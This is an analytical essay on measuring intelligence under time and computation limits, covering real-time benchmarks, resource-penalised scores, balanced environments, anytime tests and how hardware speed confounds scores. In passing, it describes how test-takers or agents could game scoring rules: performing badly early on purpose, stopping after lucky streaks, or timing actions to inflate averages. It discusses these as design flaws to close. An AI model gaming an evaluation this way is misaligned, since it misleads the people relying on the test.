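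Kang and colleagues sped up Qwen2.5 models by storing their numbers with fewer bits, which makes the answers worse if taken too far. They tested a 14-billion-parameter model in a simulation of high-frequency trading. As its response time fell from 1,302 to 713 milliseconds, its daily yield rose from 17.2 to 26.5 per cent. Further compression cut the time to 623 milliseconds, but the yield fell to 12.9 per cent, and at 558 milliseconds it was zero. A smaller model that responded in 394 milliseconds lost 12.9 per cent. These yields come from a single day's prices for two shares, so they are weak evidence about real trading profits. The simulation was also designed to give faster traders better prices, so it shows how a model performs when delay reduces profit, but not how much delay reduces profit in a real market.

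### Part of intelligence, or a second cause of success?

Speed clearly affects success in these tests, but so can things outside the model. Wang and colleagues, for example, measure a model's delay from sending a request to receiving the complete response, and they reach the commercial models over the internet. A slow connection would add to the delay and could lower a model's score in their shooting game without making the model any less intelligent.

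A system can also become more successful without becoming faster. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections with the clock stopped, and write instructions for Jev to follow. Jev then played without further help, and its average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19. GPT-6.1-sol had scored only 1.51 when it played the running games itself, so that score alone would have missed its ability to improve a faster player's results.

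*StreamDecisionBench* (2026) separates the two causes more directly by comparing models with an oracle to estimate how much of their loss comes from delay and how much from bad judgment. Most of the loss came from delay for three language models at low reasoning effort (Luna, Terra and Astra), and from bad judgment for Jev. Jev beat all three on the timed score even though its accuracy without a clock was 27.5 to 37.5 percentage points lower.

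Turning off reasoning made Terra and Luna about a second faster. Terra kept an accuracy of 81.9 per cent without a time limit, so the extra speed raised its timed score to 55.5 per cent. Luna lost 46.4 points of accuracy, which outweighed the extra speed and lowered its timed score to 30.9 per cent.

Supporters of real-time measures can reply that slow thinking, unlike a slow connection, is part of the agent. They can also point out that the "wide range of environments" in Legg and Hutter's informal definition surely includes some that keep changing while the agent thinks. If so, an agent that fails in all of these lacks some of the ability the definition describes.

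This is a fair reading of the definition, but it still combines two properties of the agent: what it computes and how fast its hardware computes it. If R1 were moved, unchanged, to hardware eight times as fast, it would produce about as many tokens in three minutes as it used to in 25, so its score at the shortest limit should rise from 0.05 to about 0.92. Its knowledge and reasoning would be no better, so the simplest description of the improvement is that decisions of the same quality now arrive in time.

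Real-time tests show how well an agent allows for its own slowness, an aspect of intelligence that untimed tests miss. An engineer steering a Mars rover knows that each command will arrive minutes late and plans for where the rover will be by then. An agent playing Snake could likewise work out where the snake will be when its answer arrives, or settle for a rough answer when a better one would take too long. Two agents with identical delays can differ greatly in these skills, so the skills reflect quality rather than speed. But an examiner can observe them only in a test that keeps running while the agent thinks.

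### Tasks with deadlines and tasks without

How much speed matters depends on whether the agent faces an external deadline. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) distinguishes environments that stay the same while an agent reasons, as in coding and most other computer use, from those that change in the meantime. When a task has a deadline, a late answer may lose all of its value or only some of it.

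| Task | What sets the deadline | Value of a late answer |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for a cow on the road | The car's speed and distance | None after the collision |
| Buying a mispriced share | Other traders | Falls as they react |
| Proving a conjecture | Nothing in the problem | As good as an early one |
| Designing a more efficient engine | Nothing in the problem | The design works equally well |

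When a deadline is fixed, as in catching a ball, speed matters up to a point. A driver who brakes in time gains little from having decided half a second sooner. In Kang and colleagues' tests with the fighting game Street Fighter, each action takes about 200 milliseconds, and they report no further benefit from responding faster than that.

In a competition, the deadline depends on how fast the rivals are. A trader who reacts in 700 milliseconds does well against rivals who need a second but badly against those who need half a second. The trader's score can therefore fall even if the trader's own speed and judgment stay the same. Such a score is useful for predicting who will win, but it is a poor measure of any one mind.

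Whether a task has a deadline depends on the situation as well as the problem. Even proofs and designs can have deadlines. If two mathematicians race to publish the same theorem, the slower one loses the credit, though her proof is no less correct. Pausing a game of StarCraft removes a deadline without changing the rules.

For a single task with a real deadline, judging in real time means using a fixed-time score with that deadline as the limit. This answers the complaint that an examiner can decide the winner by choosing the limit. But a general measure of intelligence has to combine many tasks, and somebody has to decide how many of them should have deadlines and how tight to make them. Jev does better in Pan and colleagues' running games and GPT-6.1-sol does better in most of their paused ones, so the models' ranking in a combined test could depend on the mix of games.

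## The case for charging for computation instead of clock time

A real-time score goes up when the same program moves to a faster chip. An untimed score doesn't, but a chess program that searches every line of play to the end would get full marks. To avoid both results, some researchers want to lower a system's score according to how much computation it uses, instead of how long it takes. The exhaustive chess program would get the same heavy penalty on any chip, because it would have the same number of lines to examine. Hutter's AIXI*tl* would also be penalized heavily for the amount of computation it needs.

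This proposal rests on the idea that intelligence lets a system avoid most of the search for a solution. The essay *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes the computer scientists Lenat and Feigenbaum, who define intelligence as the power to "rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks like an immense search space. "Rapidly" could mean in few seconds or in few steps, but only the number of steps stays the same on a different chip.

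Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its risks, recalls that a researcher at AGI-06, a 2006 meeting on artificial general intelligence, suggested measuring an agent's intelligence by its processing cycles per second, bits of memory and bits of sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky replied that an agent is surely less intelligent if it uses more of these to accomplish the same task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) likewise includes efficiency in its definition of general intelligence, which is the capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization".

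A later commenter objected that Yudkowsky had answered a different question. The commenter thought the researcher had in mind something like the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI systems become more capable as their builders give them more computation. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky changed the subject from intelligence to efficiency by adding "to accomplish the same task".

The commenter is right that capability and efficiency are different. A large system may solve problems that no small system can solve and still waste most of its computation on easy ones. But the researcher's list of cycles, memory and bandwidth is a poor measure of intelligence in either sense, because it describes only the hardware and would stay the same if somebody deleted every program on the computer.

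### A budget counted in instructions

Tom Schaul, Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber adapt Legg and Hutter's formula to limited computation in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*. Their version is

$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\hat{E}|}\sum_{\mu \in \hat{E}} V_{\mu,T}(\pi), \qquad K(\mu) = l(\mu) + \log \tau(\mu)$$

- *Ê* is a random sample of environments, and |*Ê*| is the number of environments in it. The chance of picking environment μ is proportional to 2 to the power −*K*(μ).
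- *l*(μ) is the length of the environment's description in bits, and τ(μ) is the computation time the environment itself is expected to need for one episode, such as one game.
- *T* is the agent's total time budget, preferably counted in processor instructions.
- *V* is the average reward that agent π earns in environment μ within that budget.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this *K* is computable. With a base-2 logarithm, doubling an environment's running time halves its chance of entering the sample, as does adding one bit to its description.

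Schaul and his co-authors considered giving the agent unlimited time and weighting its reward by the resources it used. They call this "seriously flawed", because a "hyperactive" agent that acts very fast and at random could multiply a low reward by a large number. They therefore give every agent a budget and test it in two phases:

1. The agent practises in the environment, and its rewards don't count.
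2. When the agent chooses, it switches to the evaluation phase. It can't switch back, and the environment starts afresh.
3. The agent's score is its average reward over the episodes it completes in this phase. If it completes none, it keeps whatever reward it has collected so far. An agent that never switches gets zero.

Most of these rules prevent cheating. Averaging stops an agent from scoring well by rushing through many bad episodes. The fresh start stops it from switching just before a success it can see coming. Measuring improvement between early and late attempts would let an agent raise its score by doing badly on purpose at the start, and counting every attempt would discourage agents from exploring.

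The rules leave a loophole if the environment waits for the agent. In a game of pure chance, an agent could play one episode, stop if it won, and otherwise play on. It would score 1 half the time and about 0.5 otherwise, for an average of about 0.75 with no skill. The loophole largely closes if the environment keeps running, which Schaul and his co-authors prefer for another reason. An agent that hasn't decided then passes its turn, so it misses opportunities by thinking slowly. A faster chip doesn't help if the environment advances after a set number of instructions, much as Wen and colleagues' games did after a set number of tokens.

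A budget limits how much an agent can compute, but if the environment waits for the agent, one that uses 1 per cent of its budget gets no more credit than one that uses all of it for the same result. The size of the budget also matters. Schaul and his co-authors suggest varying it, so that in a round of eight environments four have the basic budget, two have double, one has four times as much and one has eight times as much. A system that does well only with a large budget then has few chances to do so.

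### Goertzel's division by resources

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, charges the agent directly. He first defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as the ability to achieve goals in environments, giving more weight to some goals and environments than to others. He then divides by the resources used to get "efficient pragmatic general intelligence". As he restates it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), the formula is

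$$\Pi_{\text{Eff}}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T,\,Q} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,\frac{\eta_{\mu,g,T}(Q)}{Q}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

- ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(*g*, μ) is the weight of goal *g* in that environment.
- *T* is now a period in which the agent pursues the goal. τ is 1 if the length of the period suits the goal and 0 if it doesn't.
- *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that period.
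- η(*Q*) is the probability that the agent uses *Q* units of resources.

The formula can score an agent that often gives up above one that always succeeds, because it multiplies *V*, the average reward over all runs, by the average of 1/*Q*. Suppose one agent always uses 100 units of resources and earns a reward of 1, so it scores 0.01. A second agent tosses a coin. On heads it does the same as the first, and on tails it gives up after one unit and earns nothing. Its average reward is 0.5 and its average of 1/*Q* is 0.505, so it scores about 0.25, or 25 times as much as the first agent. Dividing reward by resources separately for each run, then averaging, would fix this, because the second agent's score would fall to 0.005.

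The choice of units for *Q* is another difficulty. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* combines memory, time and energy into a single number "for simplicity". Someone has to decide how many bytes of memory equal a second or a joule, and a different choice could change which of two agents scores higher.

### Counting the opponent's computation

Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011) counts the computation used by an agent's opponents instead of the agent's own. The agent plays a guessing game against a program called an evader. In each round, both choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice, and the agent wins if the digits match. The agent has learned to predict the evader if it wins every round from some point onwards.

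Hibbard sorts evaders into levels by how much computation they may use. In his example, an evader at level 5 has to choose in fewer than five steps. From level 101, the limit grows as the game goes on, so an evader at level 150 can use almost 50,000 steps in round 1,000. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it learns to predict every evader.

Hibbard reports that for any computable limit on steps, some agent learns to predict every evader within the limit, and some evader defeats every agent within it. An agent that learns to predict all the evaders within a limit must therefore use more steps than that limit allows. He concludes that the amount of computing resources is "one important component" of intelligence.

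A simpler version of the measure, in which evaders are machines with a fixed number of internal states, shows how much computation an agent might need. An evader with one state has only four possible strategies: always choose 0, always choose 1, repeat the agent's last digit, or reverse it. Hibbard's proof describes an agent that lists every possible evader, follows the first one on the list, and crosses out any that turn out wrong. With one-state evaders, it makes at most three mistakes. With two states the list has 256 entries, and with ten it has about 10²⁶. Hibbard gives an agent more credit for needing fewer rounds before it stops making mistakes, but he doesn't count the computation it does within a round.

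Hibbard's measure therefore rewards brute force, which makes it a poor answer to the complaint that untimed scores reward exhaustive search. He calls Goertzel's proposal to divide by resources an interesting idea, but sees value in measuring an agent's ability to succeed regardless of the resources it uses.

Ten years later, Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, kept the original measure's general idea of ranking agents by how fast the running times of the evaders they defeat can grow. They call Hibbard's particular way of measuring that growth somewhat arbitrary and propose alternatives. One uses the *O*(…) notation from the formulas for AIXI*tl*. An agent has measure *O*(*n*²) if it learns to predict every evader whose running time in round *n* is at most proportional to *n*².

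This version ignores constant factors, so an evader that takes *n*² steps is in the same class as one that takes a million times as many, and the speed of the chip doesn't affect the class. But an evader that takes a century over every round is also in the lowest class, because its later rounds take no longer than its first. The class shows how difficulty grows as the game gets longer, but not whether anyone could finish a game.

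Alexander and Hibbard also prove that no program can reliably determine which of two agents ranks higher on the original measure. They imagine an agent that always answers 1 until some other program halts, and then starts playing like a much stronger agent. This agent ranks higher than one that always answers 1 only if the other program halts, and no procedure can predict that for every program. The measure is therefore useful for theory, but it can't replace a timed test.

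### Who does the counting

Counting an agent's computation requires access to its workings, which a black-box test rules out. Examiners can still limit the computation of programs they run on their own computers. Hibbard mentions a tournament website for his guessing game that limits the agents' resources. This method doesn't work for people, because they can't be run on the examiner's computer.

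Even for programs, instructions vary in how much work they do. One processor may add a single pair of numbers per instruction and another sixteen pairs, so the same additions can take sixteen times as many instructions on the first. Counting FLOP avoids this problem but leaves out the comparisons and memory look-ups that make up much of a traditional chess program's work.

Computation is even harder to measure in brains, because neurons don't execute instructions. Researchers have to decide how many FLOP each signal between neurons is worth, and any estimate for the whole brain depends on that decision. If new research raised the estimate from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the computation attributed to an hour of human thought would increase tenfold, and people would score lower against machines even though their thinking hadn't changed. Joules would work for both brains and chips, but a newer chip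 can run the same program on less energy, so charging for energy would bring back the dependence on hardware that charging for computation was meant to remove.

The examiner also has to decide when to start counting computation. A programmer could search all of tic-tac-toe before the test and store the best move for every position. The program would then only have to look up its moves, so it would seem far more efficient than one that worked them out during the test. If the examiner counted the earlier search, fairness would require counting a human player's years of learning too, and perhaps the evolution of the human brain. Schaul and his co-authors count practice during the test, but not the work that produced the agent.

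### The exchange rate between quality and computation

Any score that penalizes computation determines how much an answer must improve to justify using more of it. The scores discussed so far require very different amounts of improvement for the same additional computation.

| Score | Gain in quality needed to justify ten times the computation |
|---|---|
| Untimed | Any gain |
| Deduction of 0.05 per factor of ten | More than 0.05 |
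| Deduction of 0.15 per factor of ten | More than 0.15 |
| Fixed budget | Any gain within the budget, but nothing beyond it counts |
| Division by resources (Goertzel) | Quality more than ten times as high |

Dividing quality by computation is the harshest of these penalties. If quality can't exceed 1, a system with a quality of 0.11 always outscores one that uses ten times as much computation, even if the other is perfect. Suppose a ten-instruction program answers "yes" to every yes-or-no question and is right half the time, while another program uses a billion instructions and is always right. The first program scores 50 million times as high per instruction.

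Deducting 0.05 per factor of ten is gentler. The perfect program uses eight factors of ten more computation than the other, so it loses 0.40 and wins by 0.60 to 0.50. But a deduction of 0.07 would put the ten-instruction program ahead.

A buyer with a particular purpose can set the exchange rate from the value of a right answer and the price of computation. Suppose 10¹⁸ FLOP cost a dollar, and the one-second and one-week machines both run at 10¹² FLOP/s. An answer then costs about 60 cents from the one-week machine and almost nothing from the one-second machine. The one-week machine is the better buy if a right answer is worth more than about 89 cents. If the price of computation halves, so does that threshold, although neither machine has become more intelligent. The threshold is useful to a buyer, but it depends on market prices as well as on the machines.

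Goertzel and Monroe acknowledge in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2017) that Legg and Hutter-style definitions have a similar problem, since they always depend on who defines the measure of complexity. The exchange rate adds another such choice.

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* suggests avoiding the need for an exchange rate by treating time, memory, energy and success as separate objectives. One system ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A theorem prover that finds the same proofs in half the steps, with no more memory or energy, ranks above the original. But this method can't rank the one-second machine against the one-week machine, because the faster machine is less accurate. It also can't rank the perfect program above the one that always says "yes", because the latter uses a billion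 fewer instructions.

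## Why scores per unit of time reward fast, weak systems

An examiner who has a clock but can't count a system's instructions may be tempted to combine quality and pace in one formula. Hernández-Orallo tries this on the students who spent half an hour on short exercises. The slow, careful s3 had the highest share of right answers, and the random guesser s4 had the highest number. As a compromise, he multiplies the share by the square root of the number of exercises:

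$$v' = \frac{v\,\sqrt{n}}{\tau}$$

Here *v* is the average reward per exercise (for these students, the share they get right), *n* is the number of exercises and τ (tau) is the length of the test in hours. A student who does four times as many exercises with the same accuracy gets only twice the score.

He then adds more students, including s5, who does 4,000,000 exercises at random in the half hour and gets 4,000 right. The score for s5 is (1/1,000) × (2,000/0.5) = 4.

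| Student | Exercises done | Share right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 15 | 0.67 | 5.16 |
| s2 | 42 | 0.43 | 5.55 |
| s3 | 5 | 0.80 | 3.58 |
| s4 | 5,000 | 0.01 | 1.41 |
| s5 | 4,000,000 | 0.001 | 4.00 |
| s6 | 25 | 0.52 | 5.20 |

Hernández-Orallo gives lower scores for the first four students (2.3, 2.26, 1.6 and 1) and concludes that s5 has the best result. Those four figures don't follow from the formula, though his figures for s5 and s6 do. With the correct values, s5 beats only s3 and s4. But his point would hold if s5 guessed slightly faster. With 8,000,000 exercises and the same success rate, s5 would score 5.66 and beat everyone.

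Even at 4.00, s5 outranks s3, which is odd because after about ten minutes s3 was getting every exercise right, while s5 was wrong 999 times in 1,000. The formula also penalizes longer tests. If s1 worked for two hours at the same pace and accuracy, its score would fall from 5.16 to 2.58, because √*n* would double while τ quadrupled.

### Why another formula doesn't help

Hernández-Orallo claims that with every score that increases with speed, some very fast agent with a tiny average reward likewise gets better and better scores. To show that such an agent can beat any rival, we need a slightly stronger assumption, that answering faster can raise the score without limit.

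1. Let *S*(*v*, *r*) be the score of a system that earns an average reward *v* and gives *r* answers per hour. Assume that for any *v* above zero, *S* grows past every number as *r* increases.
2. Choose any rival and call its score *B*.
3. Choose any average reward above zero, such as one in a billion.
4. By the assumption, *S* exceeds *B* once *r* is large enough. A system with this tiny average reward and that many answers per hour beats the rival.

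A score that increases with *r* may still avoid rewarding fast, weak systems. For example, *v* × *r*/(*r* + 10) rises with every extra answer per hour but never exceeds *v*. A system that is right once in 1,000 attempts therefore scores below 0.001 however fast it answers, while s3, at ten answers an hour, scores 0.40.

The proof also doesn't specify how fast the weak system has to be. Suppose the weak system is right once in 1,000 attempts, and its rival, s1, gives 30 answers an hour and gets two thirds of them right.

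| Score | Result for s1 | Answers per hour the weak system needs |
|---|---|---|
| *v* × *r* | 20 | 20,000 |
| *v* × √*r* | 3.65 | 13 million |
| *v* × *r* to the power 1/10 | 0.94 | 5 × 10²⁹ |

A rate of 20,000 an hour is less than six a second, and 13 million an hour is about 3,700 a second. A computer can easily tick boxes at random that fast. No computer could manage 5 × 10²⁹, so the last score is safe from this in practice, but that is because it hardly rewards speed. Answering twice as fast raises it by only 7 per cent.

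### Balanced environments

The weak system in the proof needs an average reward above zero, which even random behaviour earns if the test never deducts anything. Hernández-Orallo describes a robot with three buttons and a ball that alternates between two cells. Each cell has its own correct button, the third button is always wrong, and each correct press earns 0.1. A robot that always presses the first button, three times a second, is right half the time and earns 4.5 in 30 seconds. A robot that presses buttons at random ten times a second is right a third of the time but earns 10 in the same period.

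He therefore recommends *balanced environments*, in which rewards range from −1 to 1 and random behaviour has an expected reward of zero, regardless of its speed or the length of the test. A multiple-choice test with four options is balanced if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1/3, because a guesser gains 1 a quarter of the time and loses 1/3 the rest of the time, for an average of zero. Negative rewards needn't involve punishment, which would be unethical with animals. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest giving an ape no fruit for a bad result, one piece for a neutral result and two for a good one.

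Balancing removes the expected gain from pure guessing, but a fast system with a slight edge over guessing can still outscore a slower, much more accurate one. Suppose one system gets 85 per cent of the multiple-choice items right, for a net reward of 0.8 per item. At 10 items an hour, it scores 8 per hour. A second system gets 25.0075 per cent right, where guessing would get 25 per cent. Its net reward is only 0.0001 per item, but at 100,000 items an hour it scores 10 per hour.

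Luck can also put a pure guesser ahead in a single test, since the guesser scores zero only on average. At 100,000 items an hour, the guesser's total has a standard deviation of about 180 points, so it beats the solver's 8 in almost half of all one-hour tests.

### Averaging, and how to cheat it

Both problems disappear if the examiner divides the total reward by the number of items instead of hours. The solver then gets 0.8, and the system with the slight edge gets 0.0001, however fast it works. The guesser's average over 100,000 items is usually within 0.002 of zero. Hernández-Orallo likewise finds, in a comparison of scoring methods, that a fast, mediocre agent can score well on total reward in a balanced environment, but not on average reward.

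However, an agent can exploit an average by stopping at the right moment. Another of Hernández-Orallo's students, s7, guesses very fast until an answer is right, then stops. Suppose a random action earns 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a guesser stops as soon as its total is above zero. Half the time it stops after one action with an average of 1. One time in eight it stops after three actions with an average of 1/3, and one time in 16 after five with an average of 1/5. If the test is long enough, its expected average over all cases is about 0.57, close to the 0.58 that Hernández-Orallo gives for this kind of strategy. A player that didn't choose when to stop would have to be right about 79 per cent of the time to match it.

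The trick works better for fast guessers. A guesser with time for only one action gets ahead half the time, while one with time for 10,000 actions gets ahead more than 99% of the time.

Hernández-Orallo's repair is to count fewer of an agent's rewards the longer it has been inactive. If the agent has made *n* actions, the last of them at time *t*ₙ, and the test ends at time τ, its score is the average of its first *n*\* rewards, where

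$$n^{*} = \left\lfloor n \cdot \frac{t_n}{\tau} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose a guesser earns −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1, then stops exactly one minute into the test.

| Test ends after | Rewards counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5 | 0.20 |
| 1.25 minutes | 4 | 0 |
| 2 minutes | 2 | −1 |
| 5 minutes | 1 | −1 |
| 6 minutes | 0 | 0 |

Rewards from a lucky streak at the end are the first to drop out of the score. If an agent stops for good after *n* actions, its score falls to zero once the test has lasted more than *n* times as long as those actions took. A guesser that doesn't know when the test will end therefore can't secure a lasting positive score by stopping.

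An agent can still gain by waiting whenever its score so far is higher than the score it expects after its next action. Hernández-Orallo shows that no single way of timing actions is best in every balanced environment, and he accepts timing as part of the behaviour that a test has to measure. His modified average in balanced environments meets 11 of his 12 criteria, all except resistance to such timing tricks.

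The repair also penalises agents whose answers take longer and longer. If each answer comes more than twice as far into the test as the last, fewer than half of the agent's rewards count just before each new answer. This can happen when problems get exponentially harder. A faster method that only approximates the solutions might then score higher.

Hernández-Orallo says the modified average ranks faster agents above slower ones of equal performance, but this is mainly true of agents that improve with practice. If two students both fail their first 20 exercises and get all the later ones right, one who does 200 averages 0.9 and one who does 25 averages 0.2. But two students who get 80 per cent right from the start have about the same score, even if one does a hundred times as many exercises. The modified average stops fast, weak systems from winning because it gives so little credit for speed.

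Another solution is to fix the quality and measure the expenditure needed to reach it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, describes such a measure, the lowest expenditure with which an agent can reach a target score. The result is finite only if the agent can reach the target, so speed can't help a system that never gets above 30 per cent when the target is 98 per cent. But the target has to be a level of quality, not a total. If the goal were ten right answers, the guesser s4 would get there in about six minutes, while s1 would need the whole half hour.

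### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe use balanced environments and averages in a test meant for people, animals and machines of any speed. They call it an *anytime* test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and get an estimate of the agent's intelligence, which improves the longer the test lasts. They considered setting a fixed time limit for each action, but no limit suits every kind of agent. Giving every action an equal time slot would make fast agents wait. Their test instead begins with extremely short limits and lengthens them:

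1. The agent enters a very simple balanced environment with a time limit of one microsecond. Its result is its average reward when the limit expires, or zero if it hasn't acted.
2. The next environment is harder if the result was positive and easier if it was negative. A perfect result of 1 raises the difficulty by half.
3. The time limit also grows by half, and the agent moves to an environment it hasn't seen before.
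4. When the examiner ends the test, the agent's score is its average result over all the environments.

The test changes difficulty in proportion to the agent's result, which discourages deliberate failure. If any failure led to easier environments, an agent could fail by a tiny margin whenever the test became difficult, then collect high rewards on easy environments. Under the proportional rule, it has to accept large negative rewards to return to them.

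The time limits start short and grow, so a slow agent scores zero in many environments before it has time to act. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that speed matters less the longer the test lasts, but only a very long test makes it unimportant. Someone who needs a second for each action can't act in the first 35 environments, which take only three seconds altogether. A 21-minute test has 50 environments, so even a perfect player at this speed can't score more than 15/50, or 0.30. A year-long test would have about 75 environments, and the same player could score at most 0.53.

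So a fast system of moderate quality can still beat a slower, better one. Suppose a machine can act within a microsecond and averages 0.3 in every environment, while a person averages 0.8 wherever a second is enough to act. If we ignore the changes in difficulty, the machine scores 0.30 on a 21-minute test and the person scores 0.24. The person takes the lead only after about six hours. A system only slightly better than guessing would score much lower than either, since its average reward of 0.0001 doesn't increase with speed.

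Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider it "quite an assumption" to treat time and intelligence as independent, partly because exhaustive search might then count as intelligence. This is a good reason to examine how the quality of a system's decisions changes with the time allowed, but not to add a bonus for speed, because the bonus would raise a system's score even if its decisions were no better at any time limit that mattered.

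In practice, the two researchers largely separate speed from intelligence. They offer a second version of the test that limits the number of actions instead of the time, and recommend giving an unknown agent the timed version first. An agent that does badly on the timed version but well on the other is intelligent but slow. However, a very slow agent may take impractically long to finish the untimed version. They also suggest using the rewards and times recorded in the timed test to report separate numbers for potential intelligence and speed.

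Both researchers worked on a trial of a simplified prototype without a clock. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) compared 20 people from a university department with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns from rewards which action is best in each situation. The players moved around a space of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, followed a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. The players had to work out which character was which and predict where they would go. Each player made 350 moves across seven environments.

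The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, but the difference was not statistically significant. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. Q-learning also had an advantage because the team had tried 400 combinations of settings for it on environments of the same kind. The trial shows that even a balanced, averaged and untimed score can fail to measure the difference in intelligence between people and a simple program.

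A score per second would have made the comparison worse. The team estimated that people would need about four seconds per move, so they would score 0.06 points per second. If Q-learning took a millisecond per move, it would score 259 points per second, over 4,000 times as much, for play of about the same quality.

### When fast guessing solves problems

Guessing works when the guesser can easily check answers and throw away the wrong ones. Student s5 makes about 2,200 guesses a second, and one in 1,000 is right. If s5 could keep guessing at the same problem until an answer passed the check, it would take about half a second on average to solve it, and the chance of solving it within five seconds would be more than 99.99 per cent. Someone with many such problems would be right to hire s5 instead of s3, and problems solved per hour would be a sensible way to compare them. Balanced scoring would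 undervalue s5 here, because it would deduct points for wrong guesses that did no harm.

Without a way to check, the same 4,000 right answers are nearly useless, because they are mixed with 3,996,000 wrong ones.

Levin search runs all possible programs side by side until one prints an answer that passes a check. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its share of the time. If the shortest successful program has *l* bits and needs *t* steps, the search takes roughly 2 to the power *l* times *t* steps. On a machine that completes a billion steps a second, it would find a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps in about a second. Finding a 40-bit program that needs the same number of steps would take about 13 days, and finding a 60-bit one would take more than 36,000 years.

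The time needed to find a program by search grows exponentially with the program's length, so a machine that is a thousand times as fast can find programs only about ten bits longer in the same time. *Stochastic Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) measures the difficulty of a task by the logarithm of the number of computational steps it requires. On such a scale, each doubling of speed lets a guesser handle tasks that are one unit harder, whatever its initial speed. Narrowing down the possibilities by reasoning may save far more time than using a faster machine.

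Many problems also have no quick way to check an answer. Multiplying two numbers verifies a proposed factorisation, but verifying a proposed cancer treatment takes years of trials, which faster guessing doesn't shorten. In other cases, trying a wrong answer has consequences. A computer can try all 10,000 four-digit PINs in a moment on a copy of the lock. But if a cash machine keeps the card after three wrong attempts, the computer's chance of getting in is 3 in 10,000, however fast it guesses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test includes environments where a wrong action can permanently cut the agent off from better rewards, because many real environments don't offer a second chance.

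## What a time limit can reveal about two sealed systems

An examiner can avoid the trouble with rate scores by recording only how good each system's answer is when a time limit expires. If one sealed system scores 60 and another scores 45, the first did better, but the examiner can't tell whether it contains a better program or just a faster computer.

Suppose the quality of a program's answer depends only on how many steps the program has completed. Then

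$$\text{score at the deadline} = Q(s \times t)$$

- *t* is the time limit in seconds.
- *s* is the number of steps the computer completes per second.
- *Q* belongs to the program, and gives the quality it reaches after any number of steps.

Researchers often plot performance against time alone, as in *Observation Subset Selection as Local Compilation of Performance Profiles* (2012). If they count steps instead, *Q* describes the program and *s* describes the computer. The formula simplifies by leaving out memory and assuming the question doesn't change while the system works on it.

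A score at one deadline gives the examiner one equation with two unknowns, *Q* and *s*.

### Two systems whose curves cross

System A completes a million steps per second, and system B completes ten. Their programs reach these scores after *n* steps:

$$Q_A(n) = \min(60,\; 20 + 10\log_{10} n), \qquad Q_B(n) = \min(95,\; 15\log_{10} n)$$

The logarithm counts factors of ten, so it is 3 for a thousand steps and 6 for a million. Each program improves by a fixed amount whenever its steps increase tenfold, until it reaches a cap. Such caps are realistic. Hutter notes that anytime algorithms tend to level off below the best possible result in complex situations.

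| Time limit | A as delivered | B as delivered | A's program on B's computer | B's program on A's computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 60 | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| 1,000 seconds | 60 | 60 | 60 | 95 |
| 10,000 seconds | 60 | 75 | 60 | 95 |

As delivered, A leads by 60 to 45 at 100 seconds. They tie at 1,000 seconds, and B leads by 75 to 60 at 10,000 seconds. A reaches its cap of 60 in a hundredth of a second, so extra time doesn't help it, while B needs about 60 hours to reach 95. Swapping the computers puts B's program ahead by 95 to 50 at 100 seconds.

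The examiner who sees only a score of 45 after 100 seconds can't tell which program produced it, because B's program would get that score at ten steps per second and A's would get it at about three.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons over time. Hutter asks whether progress in AI has come mainly from better hardware or better software. If this year's system has a new program and a new computer, and it beats last year's under the same time limit, the scores don't show which contributed more.

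### Testing at several deadlines

An examiner can learn more by testing at several deadlines. *Best-First Heuristic Search for Multicore Machines* (2014), which compares route-finding programs, argues that a full evaluation of an anytime algorithm must consider expected quality as a function of time. A single early deadline can hide differences in ability. If Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test stopped after microseconds, a person would score zero, the same as a random agent.

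B scored 45, 60 and 75, gaining 15 points for every tenfold increase in time. A faster computer would produce each gain sooner but wouldn't change its size, so the 15-point gain is a property of the program. The cap is also a property of the program, if the test lasts long enough to reach it.

The examiner still can't tell why the gains come when they do. Imagine a program that does the same as B's but wastes nine steps out of every ten. On a computer that completes 100 steps per second, it gets the same score as B at every deadline, so no number of deadlines can distinguish the two systems. This limits Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's suggestion to report separate numbers for potential intelligence and speed. The speed number would measure how soon good answers arrive, and a less wasteful program improves that just as much as a faster computer does.

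Testing at several deadlines lets a buyer predict how a faster computer would affect each system's score without opening either system. In the formula, ten times the speed has the same effect as ten times the time. B scores 60 after 1,000 seconds, so on a computer ten times as fast it would score 60 after 100. A's score doesn't change between 100 and 1,000 seconds, so the same upgrade would not raise its score at 100 seconds.

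The formula also treats all the time as thinking time. If a system spends *d* seconds taking in the question and delivering the answer, its score is *Q*(*s* × (*t* − *d*)), and the score under a short deadline may mostly reflect the delay. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome and whose slow output did not reflect how fast she thought. The people around her assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking.

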